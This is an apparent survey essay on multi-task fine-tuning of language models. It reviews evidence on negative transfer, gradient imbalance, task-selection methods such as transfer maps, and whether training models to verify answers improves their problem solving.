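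Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, tested whether conflict between gradients predicts damage. In each repetition they took one training step on maths and then one on chat, and measured how much the second step harmed maths. The gradients were aligned in 9 of 16 repetitions, but some of these still showed substantial harm. Two measures based on gradients at a single point correlated only weakly with the damage, at $-0.19$ and $-0.22$. A measure of how far the second step reversed the first step's effect on individual tokens did better, at 0.40, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so it isn't dependable either. The experiment also covers only two steps, so it gives little evidence about which effects last to the end of training. A developer who sees the fact-checking gradient oppose the summarising gradient in a few logged steps does not yet have a good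 reason to drop fact-checking.

### One task outweighing another

A task can dominate training because it has more examples or longer outputs. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that a task can also dominate when each example is equally likely to come from any task. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming, maths, a number puzzle and questions about financial tables. The squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the maths gradient. In a second experiment with three sets of maths problems, the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others.

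The square root of 33 is about 5.7, so arithmetic had the same influence as if the developer had set its learning rate 5.7 times higher. In the worked example, a factor of two was enough to make performance on task 2 get worse instead of staying the same.

The tasks with large gradients did not also have the most left to learn, so greater room for improvement does not justify the imbalance. Programming made some of the smallest gains in training reward, and arithmetic gained the least of the three maths sets in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues drew more examples from the tasks with larger gradients, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's average fell from 61.97 to 60.48 on the four varied tasks and from 69.67 to 66.00 on the maths sets. The experiment shows that the imbalance exists, but not how much negative transfer it caused, because they did not train the tasks separately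 for comparison. It also doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning on example answers has the same problem.

Either summarising or checking could have the larger influence on training. Averaging the loss over tokens favours summarising, because summaries are longer. Averaging over examples may favour checking, because each verdict contributes the gradient of a single token, while each summary contributes an average over perhaps a hundred token gradients that partly cancel. Wu and colleagues found no consistent relation between gradient size and response length, so a developer would have to measure the imbalance.

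Changing the proportions may not solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues found that a model trained on 90 percent maths and 10 percent chat was still worse at maths than one trained on maths alone.

### Limited capacity

Training an adapter resembles the earlier example with the frozen weight, because only a few weights can change. Two tasks that could coexist in the full model may need different values for those same few weights.

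Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem (2026), in *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning*, offer this explanation for a study of 4,243 Reddit posts. They trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B to name the mental-health problem in a post (anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression or suicidal thoughts), to list the emotions, and to label the sentiment as positive or negative. The same adapter learned the tasks one after another, in two different orders. The scores are micro-F1, which for the problem and sentiment tasks is simply the share of correct answers:

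| Tasks trained so far | Problem | Emotion | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 0.293 | 0.565 |
| Problem | 0.739 | 0.466 | 0.864 |
| Problem, emotion | 0.755 | 0.470 | 0.864 |
| Problem, emotion, sentiment | 0.762 | 0.439 | 0.864 |
| Emotion | 0.626 | 0.600 | 0.946 |
| Emotion, problem | 0.682 | 0.598 | 0.939 |
| Emotion, problem, sentiment | 0.626 | 0.605 | 0.946 |

The emotion task reached 0.600 when it was trained first, but only 0.470 when the adapter had already learned the problem task. In the other order, the problem task reached 0.682 instead of 0.739. Training on sentiment then lowered the problem task's score to 0.626, where it had been before the adapter was trained on that task. Bhat and colleagues conclude that later tasks overwrite what a small adapter has learned.

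That is plausible, but they did not try the obvious test, a larger adapter. They also trained each order only once, and allowed up to ten passes through the data for the problem task and three for the others, so the effects of order and amount of training are hard to separate. The rise from 0.739 to 0.762 in the first order, which they count as a benefit of the later tasks, amounts to ten posts out of 425. The sentiment scores mean very little, because a model that always answered "negative" would score 0.939.

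Wang, Li and colleagues provide some evidence that tasks don't interfere simply because the model lacks capacity. For any one task, most of the weights they examined were inactive, so the models had plenty of spare capacity, but the active weights were largely the same from task to task. The researchers also varied the rank of the adapters in their own method, which uses eight per weight matrix, and performance was worse both above and below rank 4. This result may not apply to an ordinary adapter, because their method regroups the adapters during training and a higher rank makes that harder.

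### Habits of format and length

A model trained on one-word verdicts learns to stop after one word. If a request for a summary looks much like a request for a verdict, the model may stop too early or answer "supported" when the user wanted a paragraph. A model trained mostly on summaries may write a paragraph where a program needs one word. In both cases the model may still be able to do the task, so a drop in its score would exaggerate how much ability it has lost.

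Training on one summarisation task can interfere with another in this way too. Wang, Li and colleagues trained models on 15 tasks in sequence and tested them on all 15 after each stage. In one run, Qwen3-8B had a ROUGE score of 39.7 on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with short summaries. Its score fell to 18.2 after it trained on XSum, which pairs news articles with one-sentence summaries. The score rose again to 31.4 after the next task, which was about the causes of events and involved no summarising. A model would be unlikely to regain a lost skill that way, so XSum had probably changed the style of its summaries, and the next task partly reversed the change.

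The score fell by 6 to 22 points after XSum in all four runs that the researchers report in this detail, and it partly recovered in three. The SAMSum test set had only 20 conversations, so these figures are rough.

Bhat and colleagues report a much worse result. They trained a second model to give all three answers (problem, emotions and sentiment) in one output, and it scored 0.195 on the problem task, compared with 0.739 for the model trained on that task alone. They call this "a textbook manifestation of negative transfer", but the detailed results suggest a simpler fault. The model labelled about 390 of the 425 posts as anxiety and identified none of the posts about the other three problems. Answering "depression" every time would have scored 0.384. Before any training, the model scored 0.619 when asked only about the problem and 0.009 when asked for all three answers together, so the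 combined format itself made the task harder.

The study did not test ordinary joint training, which mixes separate examples, each with its own instruction and one answer. Its joint model also scored higher on emotions (0.545) than the model that learned the problem task first (0.439). The study is good evidence that a badly chosen output format can ruin a model, but it shows little about joint training as most developers practise it.

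A model can also pick up a habit of writing more or less varied text. Cai and colleagues found that training on maths usually made a model's next token more predictable and that training on chat made it less so. A model trained on maths and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a chat-only model. In the reverse order, the model lost only 1.3 points on maths. A verdict, like a maths problem, has one right answer, so training a model to check might also make its writing less varied, though nobody seems to have measured this.

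### How large the losses are

Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *ExT5*, made the broadest early measurement of how tasks affect each other in training. They fine-tuned a small T5 model on every pair of eight task families, each with three datasets, drawing half of the training examples from each family. For comparison, they trained the model on each family alone, once with as many of that family's examples as in the pair (equal data) and once for as many steps as the pair (equal compute). By their count, 21 of the 56 effects of one family on another were negative at equal data and 38 at equal compute.

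Summarising alone scored 27.89 at equal data and 29.36 at equal compute. Its results with each partner were:

| Partner family | Summarising, with partner | Partner alone, equal data | Partner alone, equal compute | Partner, with summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 29.05 | 38.56 | 39.76 | 37.81 |
| Entailment | 28.61 | 64.91 | 67.23 | 60.45 |
| Classification | 29.52 | 77.14 | 77.47 | 77.10 |
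| Semantic parsing | 29.30 | 72.09 | 72.79 | 78.25 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 29.28 | 68.24 | 68.35 | 61.92 |
| Questions answered from memory | 29.75 | 14.68 | 19.98 | 7.84 |
| Reading comprehension | 29.45 | 62.94 | 65.60 | 65.37 |

(Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal query.)

Summarising was the most harmful partner of the eight task families, lowering the scores of the others by 6.9 percent on average. Its own score rose with every partner at equal data, and with three of the seven at equal compute. Entailment, the family closest to checking claims, was the least useful partner for summarising. Adding it raised the summarising score by 0.72 at equal data and lowered it by 0.75 at equal compute, while the entailment score fell by 4.5 and 6.8 points respectively. The score for answering questions from memory, the nearest thing in the table to a test of factuality,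 fell by almost half at equal data when summarising was added. These results come from a small model of an earlier generation and do not measure hallucination directly, but they do not support the idea that writing and checking naturally help each other.

The losses in more recent models are smaller. Wang, Li and colleagues trained six models on a mixture of 15 tasks, three of them summarising tasks, with at most 1,000 training examples per task. They compared each result with training on the tasks one at a time. With an ordinary adapter, the average change was negative in every model:

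| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion weights) | −1.24 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion) | −0.23 | −1.02 |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) | −1.30 | −1.35 |

The average scores were between 50 and 55, so these are losses of up to about 3 percent. Results varied between repetitions by 0.5 to 1 point (one standard deviation), so the smallest of these losses can't be distinguished from zero. All six changes were negative, which is more convincing than any one of them alone. But the researchers give no task-by-task results for the mixture, and an average loss of one point could include a much larger loss in summarising.

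Across these 15 tasks, sequential training with the same adapter gave a final average 5 to 9 points lower than training on the mixture, because the models lost performance on earlier tasks as they learned later ones. This result counts against Bhat and colleagues' recommendation to train sequentially to avoid interference.

### Larger models and more varied tasks

Supporters of joint training reply that interference is mainly a problem for small models and for training mixtures with few tasks. A larger model has more room for features useful for only one task. With many tasks, the weight updates specific to each may partly cancel, leaving the updates that most tasks share.

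Aribandi and colleagues also found evidence that training on a wider variety of tasks helps. They added labelled tasks to a model's pretraining and then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The model scored 76.1 with no added tasks, 76.4 with 48 tasks from the families that had helped others most, an average of 77.0 with 55 tasks chosen at random, and 79.9 with all 107. The harm between pairs of tasks in fine-tuning was therefore a poor guide to what would help in pretraining. But the 107 tasks included those in SuperGLUE, and every model was trained further on the target tasks afterwards, which could have repaired earlier interference. A developer who uses a jointly trained model without further training would not get that repair.

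There is less support for the argument that larger models avoid this interference. In all three families that Wang, Li and colleagues tested, the larger model lost at least as much as the smaller one. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, on maths, programming, instruction following and chat. Maths rose from 0.531 to 0.563 and chat from 0.639 to 0.690, but programming fell from 0.331 to 0.260 despite the model's size. These comparisons are with the model before training, and without a run on programming alone, it is not certain that the other tasks caused the fall. Nobody outside the leading laboratories has published a comparable test on the largest current models, and the argument could still turn out to be right for them.

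The best evidence against interference between tasks comes from a small model. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on maths, programming, science, following instructions and using software tools. The model trained on all five areas together beat the specialist trained only on the relevant area on six of nine benchmarks, with about half as much training in each area. On one maths competition it scored 81.2 percent, compared with 77.7 for the maths specialist. It trailed the programming specialist by about two points on both programming tests and was almost level with the science specialist on one of the two science tests.

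One possible reason these tasks did not interfere with each other, as maths and chat did, is that this model had first been fine-tuned on 14 million examples covering most of the areas, so reinforcement learning may have had less to change. Another is that programs can check most of the answers in these five areas, whereas Cai and colleagues and Lin and colleagues mixed such tasks with open-ended chat scored by another model. Results vary even among reasoning tasks. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), mixed training was best for science and logic, but training in the best sequence was better for maths, and average accuracy ranged from 56 percent with the worst strategy to 70 percent with the best.

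*To Mix or To Merge* also reports a loss that did not show up on the nine benchmarks. Each model judged whether its own answers were correct, with its full reasoning in view. The model scored 83.3 on this before reinforcement learning and 58.1 after joint training, while the five specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1. When the models saw only the final answers, joint training made little difference (71.8 before and 73.9 after). The tests were not identical, because each model judged its own answers. Still, the result shows that a model can become better at producing answers while becoming worse at verifying them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both depend on one shared skill. It does not count against training a model to write and check together, because none of these models was trained to judge.

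## The case for measuring which tasks help which

A third group of researchers doubts that any of the general claims made by supporters and sceptics of joint training hold. They think whether one task helps or harms another depends on the particular tasks and on which is the source and which is the target. For example, training on fact-checking might improve summaries, while training on summarising makes fact-checking worse. To find out which tasks help which, a developer has to train models on different combinations and compare them.

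### Two rules of thumb

Developers who don't measure which tasks help which tend to follow one of two rules. The count rule is to train on every available task. It is based on experiments in which models trained on more tasks did better on tasks they had never seen, and it assumes that none of the available tasks does the target much harm. The similarity rule is to train on the tasks most like the target, for instance by comparing embeddings of their instructions (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). It assumes that similar tasks help each other. Because a similarity score is the same in both directions, it also assumes that if A helps B, then B helps A. Under either rule, a developer would add fact-checking to a summariser's training mixture, either because it is another available task or because both tasks compare a text with a source.

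In *TaskWeb*, Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) tested both assumptions on 22 language tasks. They trained a model on a source task, trained it further on 1,000 examples of a target task, and compared it with a model trained only on those 1,000 examples. Across about 25,000 such transfers, the effect had the same sign in both directions for only 97 of 210 task pairs. Some effects close to zero will have changed sign by chance, but with so few matches, the sign in one direction does not predict the sign in the other.

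They then trained a model with 3 billion weights on mixtures of source tasks and tested it on 11 target tasks for which it had no training examples. The five sources with the best measured transfer to each target gave an average score of 60.9. All the tasks together gave 58.2, with about four times as many examples, and a single similar task picked by hand gave 57.3. Five random sources gave 50.5, and the five with the worst measured transfer gave 46.3. Both rules of thumb, using every task and picking a similar one, beat random selection, but selection by measured transfer beat them by 2.7 and 3.6 points. None of the tasks required long answers, so the study has no results for summarising.

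The resemblance between two tasks can also be a very poor guide to whether training on one helps the other. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained a small Llama model on one dataset at a time. Training on Amazon product reviews cut its accuracy at labelling the sentiment of reviews on Flipkart, another shop, from 63.6 to 40.0 percent, while training on detecting toxic text raised it to 83.9 percent. Training on programming exercises raised the model's score on school maths problems by 9.4 points, compared with 3.6 points for training on arithmetic. Maths training lowered the programming score by about a point, which is too small a drop to be firm evidence that it harms programming. Krishna and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to the length of the training answers and the balance of their labels, so some of these effects may reflect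 the habits of format described earlier rather than changes in ability.

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) report the result closest to hallucination in *Donors and Recipients*. They trained nine models on one of four benchmarks at a time, in one of 11 languages. Training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, helped scores on the other benchmarks most, but TruthfulQA scores were also the most easily damaged by training on the others. On average, training on one benchmark raised the score on another in the same language by 0.8 points, though 11 percent of the scores fell by a point or more. These changes are measured against the model before fine-tuning, so they show the effect of training on a benchmark but not the effect of adding it to a mixture. Still, they suggest that truthfulness is worth testing separately when a developer adds tasks for some other purpose.

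### Earlier ways of choosing tasks

The most thorough approach is to try every combination of tasks. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) tried all 31 combinations of five image tasks. Adding the task of predicting which way each surface in a room faces helped the other task in 15 of 16 pairings, but the surface predictions themselves usually got worse. Pairing it with depth estimation, which also concerns three-dimensional shape, brought no unusual benefit. The effects depended heavily on the setup, and those in a small network were almost uncorrelated with those in a larger one ($r = 0.08$).

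Trying everything soon becomes impractical, because each added task doubles the number of combinations. Seven tasks make 127, and 20 make more than a million. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, therefore estimated the effects from a single joint training run. At regular intervals they took a trial step on task $i$ alone and checked what it did to the loss on task $j$:

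$$Z_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j \text{ after the step on } i}{L_j \text{ before the step}}$$

If a training step on fact-checking lowers the summarising loss from 2.00 to 1.98, the affinity of fact-checking for summarising is 0.01. If a step on summarising raises the fact-checking loss from 0.50 to 0.52, the affinity in that direction is $-0.04$. Averaging these values over the run gives a score for each ordered pair, and tasks with high scores go into the same group.

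On a large set of indoor images, the resulting groups had a 10.0 percent lower test loss than one network trained on all the tasks, though only 1.5 percent lower than separate networks. The method was 11.6 times faster than an earlier one based on training pairs. But for one of nine facial attributes in another dataset, it picked the worst possible partner, and doubling the learning rate changed which groups were best. It also measures effects over only a single step, and Lin and colleagues found that gradients at one point predicted later damage poorly in language models.

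Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, applied the idea to single training examples. They compute the gradient of the target task's loss on a handful of examples and compare it with the change in the weights that each candidate example would cause. They score each candidate by the cosine similarity of the two, which is positive when training on that candidate should lower the target loss. They then train on the top 5 percent of about 270,000 candidates. Training on this selection beat training on the full set in five of nine comparisons across three models and three benchmarks, and also in a further test on TruthfulQA.

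They used cosine similarity because short answers tend to have larger gradients. With plain dot products, the method selected too many short examples and the results were markedly worse. This fits the earlier point that one-word verdicts may outweigh summaries. The method also scores each example independently, so a duplicate scores as high as the original.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of comparing examples and found that only the gradients from LESS reliably predicted the loss on the target. But a lower loss did not always mean a better score. When they trained Llama-2-7B on the 500 or so examples closest to the target, selecting by plain text embeddings gave higher scores than selecting by gradients on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Careful selection helped less as the number of training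 examples grew, and random subsets often did as well as popular methods.

Other researchers train on each candidate task instead of using gradients. *SUPERNOVA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, ranks candidate tasks by the resulting score on each part of a benchmark, then tries mixtures of the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16.

The direction of transfer between tasks matters more for some purposes than for others. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, fine-tune a separate model on each of 309 tasks and measure how well it predicts the answers of every other task. They average the two directions for each pair and use the result to favour tasks that relate to many others, while avoiding duplicates. Across three model families, the resulting mixture beat both equal shares and shares based on dataset size, which is fair evidence that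 a symmetric measure can be useful. But they wanted one mixture for general use, where gains on some tasks can make up for a loss on another. If A helps B by 5 points and B hurts A by 2, the average is a gain of 1.5, but someone who cares only about A would lose 2 points by adding B.

### The transfer map

In most of these language experiments, each task came with its own dataset, so an effect of the task could really be an effect of its subject matter. Siboni and Rostami reduced this problem by having GPT-5-mini write all their examples from one collection of 110 papers on motor control. They trained on the 88 oldest papers and tested on the 22 newest. The examples cover eight task types:

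- filling in a missing word or phrase
- multiple choice with one correct answer
- multiple choice with several correct answers
- matching terms to definitions
- writing a definition
- explaining a cause
- answering a question that needs two pieces of evidence (multi-hop)
- criticising a study's methods

They were mainly interested in causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques, on which their two largest models scored below 22 percent before fine-tuning.

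Each run trained an adapter on 6,000 examples, none from the target. The study covered 94 different mixtures on Qwen3-32B, 94 on Mistral-24B, and 94 on Qwen3-32B with a second corpus of cancer abstracts. Runs on smaller Qwen3 models, down to 0.6 billion weights, and follow-up tests bring the total to 751 runs.

To summarise the results, they fitted an additive model:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_S \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S$$

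Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on target $T$ after training on the mixture $M$, and $\mu_T$ is a constant for that target. The indicator $z_S$ is 1 if source $S$ is in the mixture and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the estimated effect of adding $S$ at a fixed budget, which includes the effect of having fewer examples from the other sources. The transfer map is the table of these effects for all ordered pairs. To make targets comparable, Siboni and Rostami report each effect relative to the average source, so an entry of +5 means accuracy on the target rises by 5 points when this source replaces an average one.

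On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average source with definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, but multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points relative to an average source and by 1.9 points relative to leaving the multi-hop questions out. Reversals this clear occurred in only three of the 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral-24B. More often, the effects in the two directions differed in size, and they did so reliably in about half the pairs. Multi-hop questions improved accuracy on causal explanations by 10.7 points, while causal explanations improved multi-hop accuracy by only 2.6 points.

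### Choosing a mixture from the map

The selection rule is to keep every source whose $\beta$ is positive and drop the rest. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, the average source had an effect of $-0.17$ points. Adding this to the reported entries recovers the effects that the rule uses:

| Source | Relative to average source | Effect of adding it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.27 | +5.10 | Keep |
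| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +2.38 | Keep |
| Missing words | +1.27 | +1.10 | Keep |
| Term matching | +0.75 | +0.58 | Keep |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | −0.20 | Drop |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | −0.26 | Drop |
| Methodological critiques | −9.72 | −9.89 | Drop |

Dropping the last three should raise accuracy by $0.20 + 0.26 + 9.89$, or about 10.4 points, over training on all seven. Before training the two mixtures, Siboni and Rostami recorded a forecast of 9.9 points from a slightly different fit. The actual gain averaged 11.9 points over three repetitions. The model answered 20 percent of multi-hop questions correctly before fine-tuning, 22 percent after training on all seven sources, and 34 percent after training on the selected four.

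Almost all of that gain comes from removing critiques. The two multiple-choice effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Using four sources instead of seven also gives each source more examples (1,500 instead of about 857), but this is unlikely to explain the gain, because a mixture that left out only the critiques, with 1,000 examples per source, already reached 32.1 percent.

They made eight such forecasts for the two large models and the two corpora. The forecasts were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for a forecast of no change. Six of the selected mixtures beat training on everything, by 2.5 to 13.8 points. The other two, both for causal explanations, did slightly worse, but within the margin of error.

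In the same setting, choosing the same number of sources by embedding similarity worked less well than choosing them with the map. Scores for multi-hop questions and critiques on the two large models were 3.1 to 9.7 points lower. For critiques, the similar sources included multi-hop questions, the most harmful source for that target.

A simpler measurement did almost as well as the map. It ranks the sources by the target score after training on each one alone. When it kept as many sources as the map, its scores were within 2.7 points of the map's in all six comparisons on the motor-control papers. But the ranking doesn't determine how many sources to keep, and with five instead of three it scored 8.4 points below the map on Mistral's multi-hop questions. Each comparison rests on one run, so the smaller differences mean little.

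### Why the number of tasks explains so little

Average accuracy can rise with the number of tasks even when one of them is harmful, so experiments that show such a rise don't establish the count rule. Suppose three source tasks change the target score by +3, +3 and −3 points, and their effects add up. Mixtures of one source gain 1 point on average, mixtures of two gain 2, and the mixture of all three gains 3. The best mixture leaves out the harmful source and gains 6.

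A statistical fit also can't separate the benefit of having more sources from the average effect of the sources. Suppose the model includes a term $\gamma d$ for any benefit of variety itself, where $d$ is the number of sources in a mixture. If every source's effect rises by 1 point and $\gamma$ falls by 1 point, the predictions for every mixture stay the same. A mixture of four sources, for example, gains 4 points from the first change and loses 4 from the second. No amount of data can therefore show which version of the model is right. "More tasks help" and "the average task helps" are the same finding, and neither is a reason to include a particular task.

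The results fit this account. On Qwen3-32B, average accuracy on causal explanations rose from 21.3 percent with one source to 36.4 percent with six, while accuracy on definitions fell from 32.0 to 29.0 percent. The choice of sources in a mixture explained 77 percent of the variation in accuracy within each target, while the number of sources alone explained 11 percent. On Mistral-24B, the figures were 75 percent and less than 1 percent.

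The count rule is still a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know what the model will be used for, or who lacks the resources to measure. If the average task helps, a random extra task probably will too. This may be why Aribandi and colleagues got better results from adding all 107 tasks to pretraining than from selecting tasks based on measured effects between task families.

### Whether a measurement carries over

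Siboni and Rostami found that the main effects were much the same across models, so a map may not have to be redone for every new model. The maps for Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B had a correlation of 0.88, and those for the smaller Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with the Qwen3-32B map. Mixtures chosen with Qwen3-32B also beat training on everything in 11 of 12 comparisons on the smaller models, by 4.4 points on average.

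This contrasts sharply with the image networks that Standley and colleagues studied. One possible reason is that pretrained language models already share many features before fine-tuning. Even so, stability across models may not extend to every task. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that training on TruthfulQA helped other tasks a lot in one Gemma 3 model, but only slightly in Qwen 2.5 models, where it sometimes did harm.

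The map changed much more with the corpus. Correlations between the cancer map and the two motor-control maps were only 0.28 and 0.55. When Siboni and Rostami used part of the cancer data to choose among mixtures in the rest, the chosen mixture did 0.5 points worse than the widest one available, compared with gains of 5.0 and 5.8 points on the motor-control papers. The cancer corpus also had shorter documents, fewer training examples and about a tenth as many test questions, so the difference may not be due to subject matter. Critiques were still the most harmful source for multi-hop questions. Even so, it would be unwise to reuse an old map on a new corpus without checking it.

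### What the scores leave out

None of these results measures hallucination. Siboni and Rostami counted a written answer as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer, which GPT-5-mini had also written. An answer with one wrong number or a missing "not" can still be close to the reference. The rule could also reject a true answer that was worded differently, and no human checked the results.

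The rule is also sensitive to format. On critiques, 94 percent of Mistral-24B's answers had more than one sentence after training on all seven sources, compared with 0.2 percent after training on the selected mixture. The selected mixture scored 8.6 points higher overall, but the gain disappeared when only one-sentence answers were counted. The two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, barely changed under that check. The Mistral-24B gain is still in some doubt because it shrank from 13.8 to 4.8 points under a stricter version of the rule. The 11.9-point gain on Qwen3-32B has better support.

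The harm from critiques is weak evidence that fact-checking would also do harm, because the two tasks are only loosely alike. Both involve finding fault, but a critique in this study is a written judgement, about 37 words long, on whether a study's methods support its conclusions. Fact-checking compares a claim with a text and usually ends in a one-word verdict. The effect of critiques also depended on the task. They lowered accuracy on causal explanations by 2.4 points relative to an average source but raised it on definitions by 0.7.

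Nobody has established why training on critiques hurt multi-hop answers so much. Length is an unlikely cause, because the reference answers for the two tasks are about equally long. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, Siboni and Rostami trained on the same critiques and definitions in two orders. Multi-hop accuracy was 9.6 points higher when the definitions came last, which would make sense if a model that has just been trained on critiques tends to answer other questions in the same style. The experiment gives developers a reason to test the effect of fact-checking before they add it, although it doesn't show that they would get the same result.

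### What measuring costs

One run on a model with 32 billion weights took a little under an hour on a single high-end graphics processor, including the test. All 94 mixtures would take about 85 hours. A random selection of 24 runs took about 22 hours and gave a map with 96 percent of the full set's gain on Qwen3-32B. With seven sources, a developer could train all 127 possible mixtures for one target in about 116 hours, so a map saves a modest amount of time at this scale, but the time saved grows quickly with the number of tasks.

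The benefit of these measurements is less predictable than the compute they require. On Qwen3-32B, mixtures chosen with the full set of runs raised scores by 12 points on multi-hop questions but produced no measurable gain on causal explanations. Scores on the other tasks fell by 2.4 points on average, because each mixture is chosen to improve a single target task. A developer who needs one model for several purposes would have to decide how much of that loss to accept.

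Measuring hallucination would add work. In the smaller probes, about 20 of the 24 runs were usable for any one target, and each target had around 2,000 test questions. That leaves about 40,000 answers per target to check claim by claim instead of with a quick comparison of embeddings. A smaller test set would reduce the work but make an effect of a point or two impossible to detect.

A developer considering only one auxiliary task needs just the three-way comparison described earlier, not a full map of which tasks help which. For fact-checking and summarising, that means training on summaries alone, summaries with fact-checks, and summaries with extra summaries. Running each of these three times makes nine runs, which would take roughly eight hours at the speed reported here, not counting the time to check the summaries.

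## Does learning to check answers improve the answers a model gives?

Supporters of joint training expect practice at checking answers to improve answering because both draw on the same skill, but how far that is true depends on the question. To judge whether 17 × 24 is 418, a model can do the multiplication, get 408 and reject the answer, which practises the steps it would need to answer the question itself. But there is nothing to work out when judging whether Brad Pitt was born in 1961. A model that never learned the year can't get it from practice at checking unless the practice examples state it.

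### Training on verdicts alone

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests the idea on maths by using reinforcement learning to train three Qwen2.5 models only to judge solutions. At each step, the model attempts every problem in a batch eight times, and a program labels each attempt right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. The model then receives a problem with one of its own attempts and judges whether the attempt is correct. It earns a reward only for a correct verdict, not for solving problems.

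Most attempts are wrong early in training and right later, so a model could earn much of the reward by always giving the same verdict. To prevent this, the researchers put equal numbers of right and wrong attempts in every batch. They also dropped problems the model failed on all eight attempts, and spread the examples over many different problems.

For comparison, they trained the same models in the usual way, with a reward for correct answers, and then tried three ways of combining the two tasks. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in percent, was:

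| Training | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Verdicts only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Verdicts first, then answers | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to produce them. They also wrote much less. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem after training to judge answers, compared with 4,458 after training to produce them.

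Matching the usual training may not have required much improvement, though. The researchers report accuracy before training only for the smallest model, on four of the benchmarks, counting the most common of several answers as the model's answer. On that measure, it averaged 23.1 percent before training, 23.4 after training on answers and 25.1 after training on verdicts. Because the usual training barely improved this model, the modest 2-point gain over no training is more informative than the comparison in the table. For the largest model, the two kinds of training had similar averages but differed widely on individual benchmarks. Training on verdicts was 3.8 points better on one broad set of problems (MATH-500) and 6.4 points worse on a 2025 competition.

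One likely reason that training on verdicts helps a model solve problems is that it writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and often the surest way to judge a solution is to work through the problem again. The researchers favour another explanation, that the model learns to notice its own mistakes as it works. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions and asked the models to continue from there. The model trained on verdicts reached the right answer more often than either the untrained model or the one trained on answers. Noticing mistakes in this way would also explain the shorter solutions. Both explanations apply only if the problem contains everything the model needs to find the error.

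The researchers report that learning to verify improves answers but learning to answer does not improve verification. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. When the models judged solutions written by a different model, training on answers had changed their accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model's gain was nearly as big as the 5.0 points it got from training on verdicts. Training on answers does not seem to reliably help or harm checking. On very hard questions, *UQ* (2025) found that the ability to check candidate answers improved faster than the ability to produce them as models got stronger, but that the better answerer was not always the better checker.

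### Both tasks in one training run

The method in the third row of the table is closest to ordinary joint training, since both tasks contribute to every step. Compared with training on answers alone, it scored 0.9 points higher on the smallest model, the same on the middle one and 1.7 points lower on the largest.

The same two tasks worked better when the researchers trained models on them in separate phases. Training on verdicts for 400 steps and then on answers for 600 gained 1.4 and 0.6 points at the two smaller model sizes and lost 0.2 at the largest. Alternating between phases of the two tasks gained 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points, and was the only combination that beat answer training at every size. All of these runs had 1,000 steps, so longer training does not explain the gains from alternating, although preparing the verdict examples takes some extra computation.

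This is the best evidence so far that training one model to both answer and check can improve its answers. But whether the largest model gained or lost depended on the training schedule, a condition that supporters of joint training rarely mention. Conflicting gradients within a step could explain why mixing the tasks did worse, but the researchers did not measure gradients. They also do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so differences of half a point mean little. They tested only maths, and only models far smaller than the leading ones.

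A model can also benefit from checking without learning to check. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a separate verifier with fixed weights comments on a model's attempts. The model revises them and earns a reward if its final answer is right. Its first attempts also improved, even with no verifier present, so it had not simply learned to rely on the comments. Better answers after training with a checker therefore don't prove that the answering model had to learn to check.

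### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

Checking can't supply a fact the model never learned, but missing facts may cause fewer errors than one would expect. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the missing name or date. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which band played its first gig there.

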